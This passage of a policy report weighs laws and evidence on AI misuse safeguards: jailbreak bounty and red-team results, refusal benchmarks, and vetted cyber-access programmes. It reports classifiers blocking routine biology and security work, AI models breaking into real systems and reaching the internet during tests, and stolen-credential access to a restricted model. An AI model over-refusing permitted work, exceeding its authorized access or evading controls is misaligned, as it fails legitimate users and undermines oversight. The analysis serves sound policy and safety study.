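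The audit addresses the second argument for mandates, because a developer will find it harder to claim that it follows a plan it has ignored. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the classifiers stop enough attacks, so a developer could follow a weak plan and still receive a good report.

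### Europe and the federal government

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

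Open-weight models are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of a very capable open-weight model must therefore meet the same standard as OpenAI or Anthropic, even though users can remove its classifiers. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could end public access to a hosted model within hours, but for an open-weight model it would only stop new downloads from official sources.

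The act leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), imposes no duties on developers. It directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order therefore supports a form of vetted access, but only for developers that agree to it.

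The government had considered a longer review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reported that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the final order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

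The line between voluntary and mandatory is less clear in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out in October that the government had not published the framework. Developers cannot easily refuse a government request when the government has other powers over them, including the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Without a published framework, the public cannot judge whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

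The state laws could lose some of their force. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

### Proposals for open-weight models

By autumn 2026, the American debate about open weights focused mainly on Chinese models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) reported spreading concern that the government might add Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. It had not done so by mid-October, and Zhou instead described targeted restrictions, bans on government purchases and efforts to strengthen American open-weight developers.

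A purchasing ban can keep a Chinese model out of a government office, which addresses the worry about foreign software in public services, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model. Export controls have a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The government would probably have to act before publication or restrict the chips that developers need for training.

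A licence for publishing weights would be a more direct form of access restriction, but American courts might treat it as a limit on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. A broad ban would also be hard to enforce across borders.

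Industry groups have campaigned against new limits. A July 24 letter hosted by Microsoft warns against "premature" restrictions, and more than 270 organizations had signed it by August 3, according to *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a similar appeal on December 2 from the Business Software Alliance, which emphasized lower costs. Many of these organizations benefit from free models, so their opposition is better evidence of the burden of restrictions than of the risk of going without them.

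### What the published frameworks prove

The state laws hold developers to their own plans, so they can require only what developers commit to in those plans. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organization SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

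Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved considerably by adopting their competitors' commitments.

The frameworks scored especially low on whether safeguards are good enough. No company proved that its protections against misuse would meet its own standard, and none scored above 25% on this criterion. No company set a proper numerical target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described any outside verification of these protections, and both left it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators.

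These scores measure written commitments, not how well the safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues did not count system cards or research papers, where OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their evidence about classifiers. They also assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Scoring involved judgment throughout, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

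The findings still matter for the law because a court must compare a developer's conduct with its written promise. If a company promises to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level without defining the term, a prosecutor will struggle to show that it failed. Stelling and colleagues also thought it unclear what would count as a violation of a framework under SB 53.

### Prescribing a means or a result

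A stronger law could require a specific safeguard, such as a classifier that every host must run on questions about dangerous biology. An inspector could quickly check whether the classifier was running. But a host could comply with a classifier that hardly ever blocked anything, so the law would also have to specify how well the classifier must work.

Rules that specify methods also become outdated. A law based on Anthropic's first classifiers in early 2025 might have required separate checks on requests and answers. Developers would then have had to keep that design until lawmakers changed the rule, even though Cunningham and colleagues found a more robust design that needed less computation about a year later.

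The safeguard a law requires can determine whether open-weight models can be released legally. A law that requires a permanent classifier for every capable model would effectively ban publishing the weights. Lawmakers may want that outcome, but they should debate it openly rather than let it follow from a technical requirement.

Alternatively, a law could require a result and let developers choose how to achieve it, as New York's first bill did when it prohibited unreasonable risk. One company could vet its users, another could filter requests, and a third could publish weights after removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. It is hard to judge whether they have succeeded. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one proves little, and a developer cannot know in advance what a court will consider unreasonable.

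A numerical standard would be clearer. Suppose the law required that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. If the true success rate were 1%, a tester who made 299 independent attempts would have only about a 5% chance of seeing them all fail. If all 299 did fail, that would be fairly good evidence that the developer met the standard against that kind of attack.

Attackers don't make random attempts, however, and a universal jailbreak could raise the success rate from almost zero to almost 100% in a day. The law would have to require repeated tests by skilled testers and specify how much effort they should make. For open-weight models, they would also have to test versions with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. A rule on results is easier to apply to sexual deepfakes, where the harm is usually visible in the image.

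The EU combines the two designs. The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, and its code of practice offers a recognized way to comply. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This gives cautious companies some certainty and leaves room for better safeguards, but it depends on officials being able to tell a good safety argument from a poor one.

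## How well classifiers hold against determined attackers

To judge a developer's safety argument, an official needs to know how often attackers get past the developer's classifiers and how often those classifiers block harmless requests. Neither figure means much without the other, since a classifier that blocked every request would stop every attacker. Much of the published evidence gives only one of these figures, or gives the two for different systems.

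### Anthropic's first bounty

In Anthropic's first large test of its classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 outsiders to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. The researchers explained the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had counted and let them try again. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with what an unprotected model would have written.

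Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though the true figure could be between 3,242 and 7,417. They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unprotected model's answers, and only nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required roughly the same detail as the unprotected model, no report contained answers to more than five questions. The most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports combined.

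How well the classifiers held up depended heavily on the question. Only four reports contained a useful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Many of the highest-scoring reports also exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues thought the answers in them were much less useful than the scores suggested. The classifiers may therefore have been somewhat stronger than the scores imply.

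However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website. The test shows that classifiers can stop skilled attackers when the developer hardly cares about false positives, but no company could sell a product that refuses so many ordinary requests.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system, which covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds that the classifiers had not seen in training. The model refused more than 95% of the attempts with classifiers, compared with 14% with refusal training alone. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and by more for questions about chemistry. Bounty hunters had spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier system, but none attacked this version,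 where the small increase in refusals was measured.

### The same design at a usable setting

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to measuring both errors at once. They ran further bounties on four systems, all with refusal rates low enough for everyday use. Participants were given eight questions, and a jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to at least six of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave.

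| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost, relative to the original pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

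The original design did noticeably worse here than in the first bounty. Four of the 13 serious jailbreaks got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours of work. A developer therefore can't apply the result from a very strict prototype to the product people use.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the last system in the table on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, participants found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that got all eight questions answered. In a month of real traffic, the system would have refused one request in 2,000.

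The reduction in computation is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain because it is based on very few successful jailbreaks. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, with a 12% chance of one or none. The improvement in refusals also depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rate for their version of the original pair was only 0.073%, and the newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

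Bounties can also miss jailbreaks that better attackers would find. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system in the third row answer all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak may still leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 very difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This drop could matter a great deal to a novice who cannot tell which answers are wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one would reduce accuracy less. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which the loss of accuracy disappeared as models became more capable.

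There is less public information about the newer Claude Fable 5. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that outside testers in a bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak before the launch. Within days of the launch, a researcher announced a bypass. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported the company's reply that the demonstration had not got past the classifiers. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, because a model may give an alarming answer that its classifiers were never meant to block. The bypass that Amazon reported in June had much greater consequences, because it led the government to restrict the model.

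### What government experts could break

UK AISI staff have acted as attackers to test safeguards in partnership with the leading developers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025, states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so these jailbreaks caused little of the performance loss that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

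Safeguards became much harder to break, at least on the best-protected systems. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards with a publicly known weakness. The second model's took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

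This comparison covers only two models, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on other recent models. Even on a single well-defended model, the experts usually found safeguards much easier to bypass in subjects other than biology, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Bypassing the safeguards on open-weight models took about as long as on the worst-defended hosted ones.

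More capable models were not reliably safer. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into their defenses. Greater capability can also help an attacker if the model can read a language that its classifier cannot. This is a practical example of the gap between model and classifier that Ball and colleagues exploit in their proof.

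In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes hours of expert work a less useful measure of how well a classifier resists attack, because an attacker who automates the search needs less skilled labor. The host may still see many failed attempts.

### A hundredfold difference between developers

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the same attacks on leading models from four developers. They started with 67 basic jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which they tested 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

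The targets were 360 harmful requests, split equally among biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on a few requests, then ran only the promising combinations on the full set. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
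|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The difference is far too large for grading errors to explain. The researchers checked their automated graders against human judgments of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

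The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which took skilled people time to build, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstated the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 by describing it as working in every field. The full report requires success in only one field, and even the expert's combinations included no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3.

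Finding no successful attacks on Claude and GPT is encouraging but doesn't establish that the models are secure. If the random sample was representative, zero successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so as many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could work. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. UK AISI's experts could adapt, which may be why they broke every system they tested while FAR.AI's fixed attacks did not.

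FAR.AI's main test contained only harmful requests, so it measured whether safeguards let harmful requests through but not whether they blocked harmless ones. A model that refused to discuss biology at all would have received a perfect score in biology, and Fable 5 came close to refusing the whole subject until Anthropic relaxed its rules in August. Fable 5's clean result in cybersecurity also came with an unusually wide safety margin. GPT-5.6 Sol may have blocked about as many harmless requests as Fable 5 or far fewer, but this test can't show which.

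The comparison between developers is still useful to a buyer or a regulator because it shows that attackers whom Claude refuses can turn to other leading models that are easier to attack. Timm and colleagues think the developers with weaker defenses could close most of the gap by using methods that competitors have already described publicly.

### Routine research refused, hidden hazards missed

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on the same models. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can open files and run software. Sixty-one were routine tasks adapted from published research, such as a request for small proteins that bind to a component of cobra venom, which a scientist might make when developing an antivenom. The other 46 were fictional projects that looked like ordinary research but concealed a biological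 hazard, which an agent could discover only by analyzing the attached data.

The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused both kinds most often.

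The providers' filters, which act before the model has examined the data, caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters mainly react to alarming words. A request about antivenom mentions a toxin, while a dangerous request may contain nothing more alarming than the name of an attached file.

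The design of the test partly explains this result. The specialists deliberately left alarming words out of the hazardous tasks, while many of the routine tasks contained them. The filters would have done much better on openly dangerous requests, as Anthropic's own tests suggest. Wintermute and colleagues also chose the routine tasks because they resembled dual-use work, so it isn't obvious that a model should do all of them.

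A more reliable finding is that the two refusal rates rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations. Providers that caught more hidden hazards did so mostly by refusing more requests of all kinds, which a classifier that could distinguish hazardous biology from harmless biology would not have to do.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge a task's risk instead of performing it, the models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, only slightly more than the 13% they refused when simply given the task. Filters had blocked so many requests that few cases remained to study.

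These figures don't isolate the performance of classifiers. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which helped create the benchmark, acknowledges that it couldn't separate them from the other safeguards that closed providers use. The results also go out of date quickly. In a later test, LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 had the best score of any model so far, a large improvement on earlier versions. The score is a weighted sum of the hazardous tasks a model refuses and the routine tasks it completes. Someone more concerned about missed hazards than interrupted research might choose different weights and rank a different model first.

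Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% across all of a general-purpose model's traffic, for classifiers that targeted weapons. The rate among virologists could therefore be much higher.

### Why cybersecurity is harder than biology

The same method can produce a good classifier for biological weapons and a frustrating one for hacking, because harmful and legitimate requests overlap much more in cybersecurity. Few people need to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can refuse such requests without affecting most users, or even most biologists. But security staff attack their own systems every day to find weaknesses, and the commands they use may be identical to an intruder's.

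Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. The table gives its intentions for Fable 5 when the model returned after the suspension.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
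| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning systems open to the internet | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, analyzing captured malware | Allow |

The second category contains the daily work of many professionals. Anthropic explains that only the person's identity and permission separate legitimate work of this kind from crime, so it accepts the first premise of the case for restricting access. It planned to block this work until it could better limit access to people it trusted.

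The line between flaws that other tools can find and flaws that they can't also moves over time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic reasons that a jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Developers therefore have to keep redrawing the line, even if their own model never changes.

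Attackers can also check their results more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. Someone who asks for an exploit can run it on a test machine, learn within seconds whether it works, and ask again if it fails. A novice who receives faulty laboratory instructions may waste weeks and never learn which step was wrong. A jailbreak that gives unreliable answers is therefore much more useful to a hacker than to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

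Biology also has a large gray area, mostly in professional research. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Even after the August update, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Nearly all of this burden falls on a small group of people, whereas in cybersecurity it also falls on ordinary programmers, whose debugging can resemble an attack.

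A classifier may produce fewer false positives because it has become more accurate or because the developer has changed the rules. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before, but part of the reduction came from the company's decision to let everyone use the model to find flaws, including through requests that the old policy counted as risky. That decision may have been sensible, but the part of the reduction it caused isn't evidence of a better classifier.

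### What "robust" can mean

No known classifier is robust in the sense that nobody can bypass it. UK AISI broke every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

A more realistic standard is that a bypass should take more effort than most attackers are willing to put in. The best classifiers have improved a great deal by this standard. In UK AISI's comparison, the time an expert needed for a bypass rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. In Cunningham and colleagues' last bounty, the only serious jailbreak took 30 hours. That much effort is probably beyond most people who act on impulse or have no experience with jailbreaks.

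Estimates of the effort needed to get past classifiers are less reassuring when attackers are more determined. Clymer and colleagues based their example on a novice with up to $30,000 to spend, which is more than twice FAR.AI's minimum estimate of $14,000 for Claude and GPT, though the novice would also need the tools. A government can pay experts to work for months, so 30 hours of work is a trivial expense. Anthropic's post on biology safeguards cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

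Sharing also undermines this standard. If 100 people use a jailbreak that took 30 hours to find, the cost is 18 minutes each.

Anthropic's standard is that attacks should be slow and conspicuous enough for the developer to react. Participants in the last bounty averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so 30 hours at that pace would take more than 3,400 attempts. A host that watched for repeated flags would have many chances to notice the attack. But participants could continue after the classifiers blocked them, whereas a real attacker might lose the account or might spread the attempts across dozens of accounts to avoid attention.

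How quickly the developer must fix a jailbreak depends on the harm. A fix within days may be enough to stop a biological weapons project that needs weeks of help, but a hacker may need only one working exploit. A classifier with the same error rates in both areas could therefore be robust enough for biology but too weak for cybersecurity.

The evidence for this last standard is also the weakest. Anthropic's bounties, UK AISI's timed attacks and FAR.AI's cost estimates all measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not how long a developer takes to notice that someone is using one.

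## What vetted access achieves and what it costs

A classifier has to judge a security request by its text, but a vetting programme can also check who the user is, where they work and whether they do security work for a living. By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such programmes for computer security. Defenders in these programmes have found a great many security flaws. It is less clear how well the programmes keep other people out, and being excluded has harmed some defenders.

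### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but said it would not release the model to the public. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company did not yet have safeguards that would block its most dangerous output. Anthropic also expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, so it wanted the organizations behind the most important software to find and fix flaws in that software first.

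In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

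Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. It also granted access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

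Ten thousand serious flaws in two months, about 200 for each partner, is an impressive total. But it counts all flaws found, whether or not they were fixed, and no comparison shows how many the same teams would have found with a public model. Anthropic identified checking, reporting and repairing the flaws as the new bottleneck. That favors starting small, because if maintainers cannot keep up with reports from 50 organizations, letting thousands more search would mostly add to the backlog.

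The total is also evidence for giving defenders the model, not for denying it to everyone else. The benefit of denying access depends on what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in the meantime, which nobody can observe. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2019 judging whether withholding GPT-2 had prevented any harm.

### One request at each level of trust

OpenAI instead offered vetted users looser limits on models that the public could already use. It called the programme Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs it as Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three access levels that existed in May and illustrates them with two requests.

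The first request was for a program that demonstrates a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A defender might use it to confirm that a fix works. When an ordinary user asked, the system either flagged the conversation or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a website ran an affected version. The same model wrote the program for a vetted user.

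The second request was to use the demonstration against a live website, and this time the model refused the vetted user too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was giving only to defenders of critical infrastructure, built the tool and tried it successfully on a practice server. The request didn't show whether the website's owner had agreed to the attack. At this level of access, OpenAI relies on its earlier checks, the user's promise to stay within approved work, and monitoring.

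In August, OpenAI reorganized the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how each tier handled a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. It also gives the share of advanced security requests that each tier completed in an internal test.

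| Access | Model | Answer to the request | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers | Refused | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without classifiers | Refused | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber (older) | Refused | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Complied | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test, because the model's refusal training still stopped nearly every request. Daybreak Blue therefore doesn't give its users a model that will attack anything they name. But the test covers only the riskiest kinds of work, such as bypassing logins and combining exploits, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with its main purposes, analyzing malware and investigating break-ins.

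The jump from 2% to 95% comes mostly from what the model is permitted to do. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at some specialized tasks but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and on the standard version of a difficult exploit-writing test. Vetting for Red therefore determines who may use abilities that the public model mostly already has.

OpenAI has become stricter with its newest models. According to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak in late November, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faced the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, where only organizations approved for Red could loosen them. GPT-6 Cyber required a separate approval as well as Red.

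### What applicants have to prove

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. A login stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement, because the aim is to keep out someone who has tricked the owner into revealing a password. Existing users had until October 1 to comply. Anyone who later stops meeting the requirements can lose access and may have to verify their identity again.

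On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three tiers and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Breaking into systems with permission, writing exploits | Attacking critical systems with permission, such as power grids |
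| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer in practice | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must document its employer's security programme, name its leader and prove its competence, for example with professional certificates. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Even this tier prohibits activities such as extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, so vetting loosens the filters but doesn't replace them.

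Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It is less demanding about some security measures. An organization that wants Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. An honest but careless firm might attest to these measures without enforcing them.

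### Whether the gate holds

Mythos Preview was the most restricted model of spring 2026. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access without authorization on the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside contractors. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they also used information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up.

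Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and The Next Web quoted its statement that it had no evidence of any effect beyond those systems. An anonymous person familiar with the group said it had used the model for harmless tasks and carried out no cyberattacks, and supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access, but they can't establish everything it did.

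Anthropic's statement also leaves open whether its monitoring had noticed anything during those two weeks. This matters because a host that relies on catching misuse in its logs has to recognize an intruder with a valid login. People who wanted to build websites had no particular reason to hide, but a foreign intelligence service that entered the same way would have been more careful, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether one got in.

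The group got in through a contractor, not through one of the companies that Anthropic had carefully selected. At any developer, many people besides the chosen customers can reach an unreleased model, including employees, outside testers and staff at the cloud companies that run it. But because the group had only a login to a hosted model, Anthropic could shut it out.

Anthropic couldn't do that to someone who had copied the weights. Public information is a poor guide to how likely such a theft is, because California's law requires a developer to report one only if it leads to death or injury, and a company has little reason to disclose one voluntarily. The breach of Hugging Face in July gives some cause for concern. OpenAI (2026) found that, during a test, its models had exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software and moved through its research network until they reached the internet.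 OpenAI didn't report that any weights left the network, but a human attacker already inside might have used the same flaw.

Selling or lending an account is a simpler way around vetting. OpenAI forbids users to share Daybreak access, resell it or pass it on to customers. The hardware key stops a thief who has only the password, but it can't stop an owner from selling the key with the account or typing in a buyer's questions. Anthropic limits the damage from some leaks by requiring organizations to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Customers in the two higher tiers must turn off API keys altogether. Both companies' guides list these rules but don't include how many accounts people have sold, shared or lost, so they don't show how well the rules work.

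Developers can also make mistakes in their own checks. OpenAI fixed a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed, but withdrawing access suggests that it no longer trusted the original results.

Dishonest insiders are harder to stop because they pass the vetting. Someone at an approved testing firm could use the same commands to attack a client's website in the morning and a stranger's in the afternoon. The model's host sees the target's address but not the contract that permits the attack. Limiting access to a few users, keeping logs and running background checks all help, and a firm that could lose its access has a reason to watch its staff. But these measures mostly deter misuse or catch it afterwards, which is less useful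 if a single attack can do serious harm.

Vetting also depends on the classifiers that protect the public version of a model. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so anyone who can get past Fable's classifiers doesn't need a Mythos account. The same is largely true of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Cyber model built on it. Project Glasswing was different because in April attackers had no public version to jailbreak.

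Finally, knowing who is using a model doesn't ensure that the model stays within its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In a fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet while UK AISI was testing it. UK AISI is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, but it had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for the test, and vetted customers also use models with some of those safeguards loosened. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards brings risks from the model's own behavior as well as from misuse, and advises Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments.

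### The refusals at Hugging Face

The best-documented harm to a defender comes from the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. The company found that an AI agent had entered its systems, stolen credentials and moved between several of its internal networks. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), it wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. To do this, staff had to submit the attacker's real commands and exploits, but the safeguards on the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests.

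They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own computers. They used it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including stolen credentials, also stayed inside the company.

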